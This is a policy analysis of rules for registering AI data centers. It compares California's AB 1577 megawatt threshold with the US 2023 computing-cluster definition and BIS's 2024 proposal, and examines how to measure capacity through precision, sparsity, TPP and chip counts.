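# Capacity thresholds and aggregation rules for registering AI data centers

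## The parts of a registration rule

A registration rule for AI data centers requires someone, usually the company that runs the facility, to tell a government agency that the facility exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* defines a data center, in its simplest form, as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. Many data centers do ordinary work for banks, hospitals and social media companies. AI data centers hold chips designed for the arithmetic of AI, which companies use to train models and then run them for users. Registration is a lighter duty than licensing because the operator has to report but doesn't need permission.

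California enacted a rule of this kind on September 21, 2026. Assembly Bill 1577 directs the state's Energy Commission to set up a registry process for data center operators, according to KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026). The bill's definition of a data center determined who it covered, and that definition changed during drafting. According to DLA Piper (2026), the version introduced in January covered every data center with an installed electrical capacity of 500 kilowatts or more. By April, the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 1577* (2026) shows, a data center meant a room, or a portion of a room, in a building. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1577*, refers to a facility or part of a facility and starts at 10 megawatts (MW), twenty times the original threshold. The bill was about energy reporting throughout, but a company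 with a 2 MW server floor, which the first draft would have covered, has no duty under the law.

### Why a government would want the list

Electricity planners have the most immediate use for a register. In *Information Is Power*, Maksimov compares their position to the US government's in the 1973 oil crisis. Officials had relied on voluntary industry reports and found they had no credible statistics to base policy on. Congress then created the bodies that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA). Maksimov argues that data centers now pose a similar problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that their share of US electricity use will rise from 4.4% to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest level of alert over their behavior. In Virginia, voltage fluctuations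 once caused 60 data centers to drop off the grid and switch to their own generators, and grid operators had to cut power-plant output quickly to offset the surplus.

Utilities learn a facility's peak demand when it applies for a connection. But Maksimov notes that most of the largest cloud companies publish only company-wide totals, and Amazon's could combine its data centers with its warehouses and grocery stores. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* describes three voluntary pilot studies, for which the EIA identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one facility. The studies may produce good statistics, but they cannot produce a complete list of facilities, because companies can decline to take part or report on only one.

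Residents and their representatives want to know who is building data centers near them. The Data Center Oversight Act, a federal bill, would have the EIA publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). Another bill would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*).

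Registration also supports oversight of AI itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating AI through computing power, or "compute": large training runs need infrastructure that uses so much electricity that it can be detected, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and computing operations, unlike ideas and data, can be counted. A list of facilities is an early step in any such scheme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that an inspector often has to know where chips are before checking what they are doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists reporting of large data centers as a basic requirement of a domestic regime, along with notice of major training runs, information about security, and the results of safety tests.

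These purposes require different lists. A grid planner cares mainly about megawatts, since a hall of hard disks can strain a substation just as a hall of AI chips can. The planner also cares somewhat about what the computers are doing, because training runs can make demand jump or fall in under a second. An AI regulator could ignore the hard disks but would want to know whose models run on the chips.

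The best public substitute for a mandatory register is a database that Epoch AI, a research organization, builds by finding facilities through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its gaps give some idea of what mandatory registration would add. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody outside the industry knows the total capacity deployed. Epoch AI also warns that the database misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could account for a significant amount of computing.

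### The hardware and its vocabulary

The smallest unit relevant to a registration rule is the accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A server combines several accelerators with general-purpose processors, memory and network connections. Servers are mounted in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work.

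Accelerators differ in speed, so the number of them is a poor measure of capacity. Peak operations per second (OP/s) is the maximum number of arithmetic operations the hardware can do each second, according to its specification. Engineers write it as FLOP/s when the numbers are floating-point. The peak depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number, and is usually higher at lower precision. Epoch AI's database converts peak performance at 8-bit precision into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

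Servers form a cluster when the network joining them is fast enough for them to work together on one computing job. A cluster may fill part of a building or several buildings. A campus is a group of data-center buildings on the same or neighboring land, whether or not their machines are networked together. A site, as used here, is the set of buildings that a particular legal rule treats as one facility, so one campus can be a single site under one law and four sites under another.

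Different companies can also own, run and use a data center. In colocation, one company runs the building and tenants install their own machines in it. An enterprise data center serves only the company that owns it. At the AI campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is developing the site, Oracle owns the accelerators, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI therefore records the owner of the chips separately and cautions that this company may not own or operate the facility. For 25 of the 96 data centers in that version of its database, it names no user.

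Electrical terms need the most care because a single building has several valid power figures. IT load is the power used by servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Connected load is the total electrical demand that a site's equipment, including cooling, could place on its supply. Epoch AI's overview of AI data centers puts total facility power 20% to 50% above the IT figure, and average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity. So a building with 10 MW of IT capacity might have 12 to 15 MW of total capacity and draw an average of about 7 to 12 MW over a year. A law that sets a 10 MW threshold needs to specify which figure the threshold applies to, or it will be unclear which buildings are covered.

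### Six choices

Every registration rule settles six matters, even if its drafters overlooked some of them. The first two, the measured quantity and the threshold, form the trigger that creates the duty to register. California's law is an example.

| Choice | What the rule has to settle | California's AB 1577 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Operations per second, number of accelerators, network speed, power, or a mixture | "Electrical capacity" |
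| Threshold | How much is enough | 10 MW |
| Physical boundary | Which rooms, buildings or land make up one site | "A facility, or part of a facility" |
| Aggregation rule | Which machines, buildings or owners to add together before comparing the total with the threshold | None stated |
| Person who must register | Building owner, operator, tenant or user of the machines | Whoever oversees daily operations for the entire facility |
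| Start of the duty | Plan, permit, first power or full operation | Permit application for the local agency, first power for the Energy Commission |

The law never defines electrical capacity. Elsewhere, the text that GovBuddy carries has operators report three different figures: the peak capacity anticipated in their request for a grid connection, their maximum electrical load, and the installed capacity of their IT equipment. A facility with 8 MW of IT equipment and 30% on top for cooling and losses has a total of 10.4 MW, so it must register if the threshold applies to the total but not if it applies to IT equipment alone. The UK's proposed rules on the cyber security of data centers are more precise. They measure "rated IT load", which is the power supply to installed IT equipment in normal operation, according to the UK government's policy paper. The US computing-cluster definition of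 2023 instead used computing speed and network speed, while the grid registries that US authorities began building in 2026 use electrical demand.

A threshold can vary by type of facility. The UK scheme starts at 1 MW in general but at 10 MW for enterprise data centers, so it covers a 5 MW hall that rents space to tenants but not an identical hall that serves only its owner. This distinction makes more sense in a law about essential services than in one about electricity, because an outage at a shared facility affects many businesses at once.

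California's text is loose about the boundary of a data center. It calls for "any physical addresses" associated with a data center, which suggests that one data center can have several, but it does not specify when two buildings are one facility. The aggregation rule has to settle that. Some definitions use almost no physical boundary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts a cluster or data center as large-scale once its capacity matches that of thousands of advanced AI chips, and those chips may be in many different places. The difficulty with such a definition is deciding what unites the locations. Candidates include the network and common control, which is the legal test of whether one party can direct the decisions of several facilities or companies.

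A registration rule specifies who must register, which determines whose identity the government learns. California chose the operator of the whole facility, "regardless of the individual parties that may rent or host equipment" there. This suits an energy agency, since the operator has the electricity bills. For AI oversight, it could produce a register that lists mostly landlords rather than the companies using the computers. The law also exempts publicly owned facilities and publicly funded research facilities, among others, so a state university's supercomputer would not appear however large it was.

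According to Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills Addressing Energy And Noise Reporting*, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and its annual reports will also cover existing data centers, but it sets no deadline for the Energy Commission to create the reporting process. Data centers may therefore have to wait for that process before they can report, even after the law takes effect.

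### Two kinds of error

A definition can miss facilities that matter and catch ones that don't, but which facilities matter depends on the register's purpose. California's law was written for energy planners, and its register would make both errors if someone used it to find places capable of serious AI training. It would omit a facility with 9 MW of total power, which is about 7 MW of IT load. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a fair figure for recent hardware, that facility could hold the equivalent of 7,000 H100s, which is within the "thousands of high-end AI chips" that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats as large-scale. The register would include a 12 MW facility that stores bank records.

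Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. California's original threshold of 500 kilowatts would have covered the 9 MW building, but also every modest server hall above that size. Changing the quantity measured, or the boundary, can sometimes reduce both errors. For example, a rule that counted accelerators would cover the 9 MW building and exclude the bank. However, accelerators are harder to verify from outside than a grid connection, and an agency will miss some facilities if it can't check whether they meet the threshold.

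Which error is worse also depends on the rule's purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets a standard under which governments can rule out covert, dangerous development only if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and verifiably doing something else. By that standard, one missed facility could be worse than a hundred needless registrations. A forecaster of electricity demand can tolerate scattered omissions far better, though not systematic ones. The 60 data centers in Virginia mattered to the grid because they disconnected from it together, and a rule that applied its threshold to each building separately might have covered few of them. Needless registrations also create paperwork for firms and take up the time of an agency with a small staff and a long register.

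### An example campus

Applying different rules to the same hypothetical case makes them easier to compare. Suppose one company owns four neighboring buildings, each with 30 MW of IT load and accelerators equivalent to 30,000 H100s. The buildings open six months apart, so the fourth opens eighteen months after the first. Two tenants install and run the machines. The company also owns an identical fifth building 10 km away.

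The ratio of 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt is realistic. When two buildings were operating at Abilene, Epoch AI's figures for the site were 254,674 H100-equivalents and 206 MW of IT power, or about 1,240 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt, for a site with a mixture of older and newer chips. The invented buildings are smaller than the first two at Abilene, which each had over 100 MW of IT power. The example uses 30 MW buildings because that size is above some thresholds now in use or under discussion and below others. It does not specify how the tenants share the buildings or whether a fast network connects them, because some rules depend on those facts.

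## The US computing-cluster definition of 2023 and 2024

Almost three years before California's law, the federal government tried to register AI computing by counting operations per second. Section 4.2 of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an order on AI policy dated October 30, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. The first applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The second applied to companies, individuals and organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster", which had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

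The order told the Secretary to define such clusters, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, an interim one covered a set of machines in one data center, on a network of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

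### The order's wording

The words "physically co-located in a single datacenter" set the physical boundary. The order defines 33 terms, but not "datacenter" or "cluster". *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, describes a data center as the facility that hosts clusters. That description leaves open whether four neighboring buildings count as one facility or four.

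Whether the example campus has to be reported depends on what "datacenter" means. Each building has accelerators equivalent to 30,000 H100s, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 8-bit precision. That is below the threshold, so no report is required if "datacenter" means a single building. If it means the campus, and a fast enough network joins the buildings, the four together reach 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is well above the threshold. The fifth building, 10 km away, is not part of the datacenter on any ordinary reading.

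The network condition separates a cluster from a roomful of unrelated servers. "Transitively connected" means that if machine A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same set even without a direct link. The order doesn't specify where in the network to measure the 100 Gbit/s.

The capacity condition uses the theoretical maximum, so an owner can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their specified speed, without measuring actual use. The figure of 10²⁰ is easiest to understand alongside the order's threshold for models, which was 10²⁶ training operations. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach that total in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% of peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, it would need about a month. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the cluster duty as applying to clusters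 that developers could use for such runs.

But a developer could do the same run on a smaller cluster over a longer period. At a fifth of the threshold capacity, it would take about five months, and the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster. The government could still have learned of the run through the separate reporting duty on model developers, so this gap is less serious than it would be in a scheme that registered only facilities.

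The order counts both integer and floating-point operations, so an owner could not avoid the definition by rating chips only in integer operations. It doesn't specify a numerical precision, though, so the same chip can have several peak speeds. The closing words, "for training AI", are also somewhat unclear, but they describe the machines' capacity, which suggests that hardware able to train models qualifies even when it is used for something else.

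The order requires reports from companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, and more than one company can fit that description. At Abilene, Oracle has clearly acquired a cluster. Crusoe, as the site's developer, arguably possesses the machines too, while OpenAI may use them without possessing them. Unlike California's law, the order covers the owner of the chips, which is more useful for AI oversight, but it doesn't necessarily cover the company training the models.

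The order also used the definition in a planned reporting requirement. It directed Commerce to propose rules, under emergency economic powers, that would make US cloud companies report foreign customers training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set other criteria, a model counted if it required more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the definition. The cluster condition narrowed the requirement, because a foreign customer who spread the training over several clusters, each below 10²⁰ operations per second, could have fallen outside it.

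### The survey of January 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The White House announced that month that Commerce had begun requiring companies to report on the most powerful models and on large computing clusters. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), the announcement apparently referred to this survey.

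BIS chose which companies to survey. According to its later notice in the Federal Register (2024), these were companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" dual-use foundation models. A company that owned a large cluster but built no models might never have received the survey. The questions also seem to have been mostly about models. In its comments to BIS, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) discusses survey questions on performance benchmarks, outside evaluators and pauses in development.

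*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the order showed that reporting based on computing power is administratively workable, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to evade the duty. The survey shows only that BIS could question companies it had already identified. A register also requires finding owners the agency doesn't know about, which the survey couldn't test because BIS chose the recipients.

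### The proposal of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have replaced the single survey with regular reporting. It kept the 10²⁰ figure but changed much of the surrounding wording.

| Element | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | No condition | Adds clusters that extend over several buildings or sites |
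| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Removes clusters with slower links |
| Capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ | Makes clear that the figure is a floor |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded | Removes clusters that qualify only on inflated ratings |
| Multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Two operations | Fixes the method of counting |
| Precision | Not stated | Not stated | None |
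| Conduct | Acquire, develop or possess | Acquire, develop or come into possession, or plan to within six months | Adds plans; may remove clusters already in place |
| Who reports | Companies, individuals and other organizations | "Covered U.S. persons" | Limits the duty to people and entities with a US connection |

Dropping the single-data-center condition removed the need to decide what a data center is. On the example campus, the four buildings would count together if the network between them was fast enough, and so could the fifth, 10 km away. BIS didn't explain the change in the notice. But the proposed regulation still required "data center networking", another undefined phrase, and an owner could argue that it excludes a long-distance fiber line between two sites. BIS probably meant to include such lines, because it wrote only "networking" in the notice's request for comments.

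Raising the network figure narrowed the definition. Data-center network links commonly run at 100, 200 or 400 Gbit/s. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links met the order's test but would have failed the proposed one, even if it contained a hundred thousand accelerators. BIS gave no reason for this change either. Because the other amendment widened the definition, the proposal could have removed a campus with 200 Gbit/s links from the register while adding a pair of distant sites with faster links.

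The phrase "without sparsity" rules out a doubled peak speed that manufacturers often advertise. Some accelerators can skip part of the work when the numbers in a calculation include zeros in a fixed pattern, and the doubled figure applies only to that case. Most training gets no benefit from it. If the owner of the example campus used the doubled figure, a single building would reach 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second and qualify alone. Without sparsity, the building reaches 5.9 × 10¹⁹ and does not.

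The note on counting prevents the opposite error, understating capacity. AI computation consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate. Counting this as one operation would halve a cluster's apparent capacity, and two of the example buildings together would drop from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to below the threshold. BIS counted it as two, following industry convention, so owners who already used manufacturers' figures would not have had to change them.

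The new verbs could have excluded existing clusters. An owner comes into possession of a cluster only once, even if it then possesses the cluster for years. Read literally, the proposed regulation covered new clusters and plans for them, so a company that had finished its cluster in 2022 might have had nothing to report. The explanatory part of the notice, however, refers to anyone who "possesses" a qualifying cluster and to companies that "have developed" one. BIS apparently meant to include existing clusters, but the operative text did not clearly do so.

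BIS defined covered persons as US citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* points out that the proposal doesn't mention subsidiaries. A US company that built a cluster abroad through a foreign branch would have been covered, but a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary that built the same cluster would apparently have had no duty of its own.

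### What commenters objected to

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024. Trade associations complained about measurement, among other things. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) asked for consistent guidance on measuring and reporting computing power, and SIIA noted that companies calculate it in several ways. Both recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Those principles cover the total computation used to train a model. Adopting them would have helped with the 10²⁶ threshold, but the cluster threshold would still have had no stated precision.

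The proposal partly answers the complaint, since it settled how to count sparsity and multiply-accumulates. "Theoretical maximum" can reasonably be read as the highest speed at any precision suitable for training. Under that reading, the same cluster could cross the threshold without added chips, because developers keep finding ways to train with fewer bits. Naming a precision would have been a simple fix.

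The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology-policy think tank, objected to using computing power at all. In its letter, Hodan Omaar argued that computing power is a poor measure of a model's risk, because some models that need a lot of computation pose little threat, while smaller, better ones may pose more. She wanted BIS to use performance thresholds instead, in line with draft guidelines from the government's AI Safety Institute that recommended assessing capabilities. She accepted that information about the AI industry would be useful to the government.

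The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, conceded much of this. MIRI (2024) wrote that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, and that later refinements or extra computation during use could make a model more capable without a larger initial training run. It still considered training computation the best available measure and recommended updating the thresholds regularly.

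Omaar's argument is stronger for models than for clusters. A regulator can test a model's performance once the model exists, but can't test a cluster this way, and the cluster's owner may not yet know which models it will train. Capacity is one of the few things an agency can know about a cluster in advance. Her objection does show that a register of large clusters would be a poor list of dangerous models. However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the order's requirements as a way to increase oversight through reporting, and a loose connection to risk matters less for a threshold with that purpose than for one that triggers a ban or a license.

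The proposal listed four topics on which BIS would question companies, all about models or general security risks. MIRI asked for a fifth, covering the location, capabilities, use and security of computing clusters. BIS had left itself free to ask about other matters, but its list omitted the cluster details that the order specifically required.

Commenters agreed most about the burden of reporting. BIS estimated that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or 333 hours each for 15 companies, the most it expected. CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) all called this estimate too low. The Chamber said it had consulted its members, but none of the three offered another number. The Chamber also described 333 hours as the maximum per company, but it is the lowest average that fits the estimate. With five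 companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

BIS had already answered some of this in its notice, arguing that the companies above the thresholds were all well-resourced technology firms and that those with no changes could file a short statement. Much of the work the Chamber describes comes from questions about models, which engineers, evaluators, business forecasters and lawyers must answer together. Registering only a cluster's location and capacity would take far less work, so the associations' complaint is little evidence of how burdensome a register limited to facilities would be.

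The legal basis is also open to question. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare US industry to supply the national defense. A continuing duty to report commercial computers, many of which have no defense customer, is only loosely related to that purpose. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need foundation models to remain competitive, so the government needed to know how many US companies were developing those models or had the hardware to do so. BIS added that the information would help ensure that the technology was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and had a limited risk of misuse.

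The Act's wording gives BIS considerable support. It allows the president to obtain information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense, and BIS already surveyed industrial sectors under it for the Defense Department, NASA and others. The January 2024 survey fits that practice well, but quarterly reports with no fixed end date look more like ordinary regulation than a study, even though BIS called them part of an "ongoing assessment". The case for clusters is also less direct than the case for models, because in this argument clusters matter to defense only through the models that someone might train on them.

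### Revocation and the unfinished rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its interim definition of a cluster, through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but that order came three days later and required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order.

BIS appears never to have finalized the proposed rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as unfinished in November 2024. In February 2026, an automated tracker's page for BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* still showed no matching final rule. The proposal had cited three authorities: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order delegating the president's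 powers under the Act, and Executive Order 14110. Only Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025. A later administration could propose a similar register under the other two, as long as Congress keeps the Act's information-gathering powers in force.

The 2026 measures described earlier, California's law and the federal bill on environmental footprints, set their thresholds in megawatts instead of reusing this definition. The agencies they would serve have little use for a count of operations per second.

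## Peak operations per second and chip counts

An agency that oversees AI can estimate the computing capacity of a site without entering it, if it has a list of the chips there and the manufacturers' ratings for them. The site's peak capacity C is the number of chips of each type multiplied by that type's peak speed, summed over all the types:

C = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ

Here n is the number of chips of one type, and r is that type's peak operations per second (OP/s). Every r has to be given at the same numerical precision, and the rule has to specify which precision that is.

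A site with 20,000 H100s and 4,000 Rubins, Nvidia's newest accelerator, would have a combined peak of 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision, just above the threshold in the 2023 order. Each H100 contributes 1.979 × 10¹⁵ and each Rubin 17.5 × 10¹⁵. At 16-bit precision, the same chips total 3.6 × 10¹⁹, well below the threshold. Nvidia lists no 4-bit speed for the H100, so a rule that specified 4-bit precision would also need a fallback for older chips, such as their 8-bit rating.

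Chips never reach their peak speed on real work because they wait for data from memory and from each other, and in a large cluster some are always broken or idle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, assumes 50% utilization when estimating the cost of training runs. A rule could use achieved performance, which is closer to what a site produces, but whether a site had to register would then depend on its software and could change from week to week. The example campus has an 8-bit peak of 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. It would be above the threshold at 50% utilization, where it achieves 1.2 × 10²⁰, but below it at 40%, where it achieves 9.5 × 10¹⁹. An owner could therefore get off the register by running its chips less efficiently. Peak capacity is the better basis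 for a trigger because it changes only when someone adds, removes or replaces chips.

### Dense and sparse ratings

Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both are sparse ratings, the kind that BIS's 2024 proposal excluded. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a guide for users of a German computing cluster, notes that the values without sparsity are half as large, so the dense ratings are about 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Because 1,979 is both the sparse 16-bit rating and the dense 8-bit rating, someone who copies it without its label can be wrong by a factor of two.

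Halving the sparse rating gives the dense rating for the H100, but not for every chip. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra at 20 × 10¹⁵ sparse and 15 × 10¹⁵ dense 4-bit operations per second. The corresponding figures for Rubin, the next generation, are 50 × 10¹⁵ and 35 × 10¹⁵.

The convention also varies between product pages. Nvidia's 8-bit figure for the H100 is sparse, while its 8-bit figure for Rubin is dense. Dividing the Rubin figure by the H100 figure gives a ratio of 4.4, but the ratio of their dense figures is 8.8. A rule should therefore require the manufacturer's dense rating instead of letting owners derive one.

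### How many chips make 10²⁰

At dense ratings, 101,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, and 50,500 reach it at 8 bits. Reaching that rate takes far fewer of the newer chips.

| Accelerator | Chips needed at 16-bit | At 8-bit | At 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | No 4-bit rating |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

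The table's 16-bit figure for Blackwell Ultra is inferred from Nvidia's 16-bit rating for a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia gives no dense equivalent for that rating, but the rack's 8-bit rating matches the chip's sparse one, so the 16-bit rating is assumed to be sparse too and is halved.

A company would reach the order's threshold with about 350 Rubin racks if operations are counted at 16-bit precision, or about 40 at 4-bit precision. Nvidia also publishes ratings for a whole site of 40,000 Rubins. In TF32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits, the site is rated at 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just under the threshold. The rating rises to 1.6 × 10²⁰ at 16 bits and to 2 × 10²¹, twenty times the threshold, at 4 bits with sparsity.

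Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noticed in the week President Biden signed the order that it didn't specify a numerical precision. The publication guessed that the White House meant 16 bits, because AI companies usually quoted their performance that way. The guess was reasonable in 2023, but the order used the theoretical maximum "for training AI", and Nvidia now lists a 4-bit training speed for Rubin. Nvidia had presented the 4-bit format on Blackwell Ultra mainly as a way to run models. A company with 20,000 Rubin chips would be below the threshold if the order meant 16 bits, but at seven times the threshold if the order is read literally and 4-bit operations count.

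The numerical precision a rule specifies can also change when a duty starts. Suppose the example campus contains actual H100s and the rule treats its four buildings as one site. The campus crosses 10²⁰ operations per second when the second building opens if the rule counts 8-bit operations, but not until the fourth opens a year later if it counts 16-bit operations.

A rule that specifies only the number of bits is still ambiguous, because a chip's integer and floating-point ratings can differ. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra rack at 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 24 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit integers, a thirtyfold difference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains that the chip gained 4-bit speed by giving up integer and 64-bit performance. If a rule said only "8-bit", an owner could use the integer figure to avoid registration.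 Specifying "the highest dense rating at 8 bits, integer or floating-point" would prevent that.

### Total processing performance

US export controls account for numerical precision by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. The result is the chip's total processing performance (TPP). If a chip doubles its speed by using numbers half as long, its TPP stays the same.

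Multiplying speed by bit length gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832 at both 16 bits (989.5 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). Rubin's TPP is 140,000 at both 4 and 8 bits but 64,000 at 16 bits, so the multiplication reduces an almost ninefold difference between its raw 4-bit and 16-bit speeds to 2.2 times. The remaining gap comes from how Nvidia designed the chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, calculates that Rubin's dense 4-bit and 8-bit speeds are about 3.5 times those of the earlier GB200, while its 16-bit speed is only about 1.6 times as high. A rule can account for this gap by using each chip's highest TPP.

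To convert the old threshold, a drafter still has to decide once which bit width the 10²⁰ operations per second referred to. The threshold converts to 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits, which is 101,000 H100s or 11,400 Rubins, and to 800 million TPP and half as many chips at 8 bits. Settling this in the text of the rule prevents owners from choosing the bit width themselves.

Exporters already add up TPP across large numbers of chips. The export rules that CustomsMobile reproduces require license applicants to report each item's total TPP, calculated by adding the TPP of every integrated circuit. As of February 2025, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s or 192 Rubins. A company registering a data center would add up the TPP of its installed chips in the same way.

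TPP's main weakness is that it measures only arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it is essentially an H100 with more memory (141 gigabytes, up from 80) and faster memory (4.8 terabytes per second, up from 3.35). But when a chip runs a model for users, it has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does.

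In a rule on sales to China and Macau, BIS (2026) offered case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 only if their total memory bandwidth was also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that this bandwidth is the combined rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory chips. A register of data centers that could train large models probably doesn't need a memory test, but a register also meant to find data centers serving many users would be weaker without one.

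Nor does a TPP total show whether the chips can work together, so the rule still needs a boundary or a network condition.

Unusual number formats also complicate TPP. Nvidia's 4-bit format stores numbers in blocks of 16, and each block shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits on average. Blackwell Ultra's TPP is 60,000 if the bit length is 4 and 67,500 if it is 4.5. A definition can settle this by specifying which bit length to use. It's harder to judge how much useful work a 4-bit operation does. Nvidia claims that the format is nearly as accurate as 8-bit numbers, often within about 1%. If so, TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one for almost the same useful work. But the claim comes from the manufacturer and concerns running models, so it's weak evidence about training.

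The government has abandoned a computer performance formula before, because officials concluded that it wrongly equated systems built from cheap, widely available processors with specialized supercomputers (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

### Counting chips

A rule could count accelerators instead of using their ratings. The count is easy for an owner to make and for an inspector to check, but it becomes a worse measure of capacity as chips diverge in performance. With a threshold of 50,500 chips, a site with 50,500 H100s would have to register, but a site with 50,000 Rubins would not, even though its capacity at 8 bits would be almost nine times as large.

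The word "chip" also needs a definition. Nvidia's specification lists 12 chips in a single Rubin GPU, because it includes the memory, and 1,296 in a rack of 72 GPUs. The processor itself may consist of several pieces of silicon. Blackwell Ultra has two, joined so that software treats them as one accelerator. The most practical unit is whatever the manufacturer sells as one accelerator, and the agency can keep a list of the models that qualify.

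Spare chips can determine whether a site near the threshold has to register. A site with 50,000 installed H100s has an 8-bit capacity of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just under a threshold of 10²⁰. Including another 1,000 kept in a storeroom to replace failures brings the total to 1.01 × 10²⁰. Counting only installed chips more accurately measures what the site can do today. Counting every working chip on the premises is easier to check against delivery records and avoids disputes over machines that someone unplugged before an inspection. If owners only have to register, the second method seems better, since it places little burden on an owner whose installed chips are slightly below the threshold.

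### H100-equivalents

Converting every chip into H100 equivalents keeps the simplicity of a count and corrects for differences in speed. The agency publishes a table of how many H100s each chip model equals, and the owner multiplies the number of chips of each model by that figure and adds the results. A site with several generations of hardware is no harder to assess than a uniform one, but the total depends on which quantity the agency uses to compare chips.

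| Basis of comparison | H100s matched by one Rubin |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 3.6 |
| 16-bit speed | 4.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.7 |
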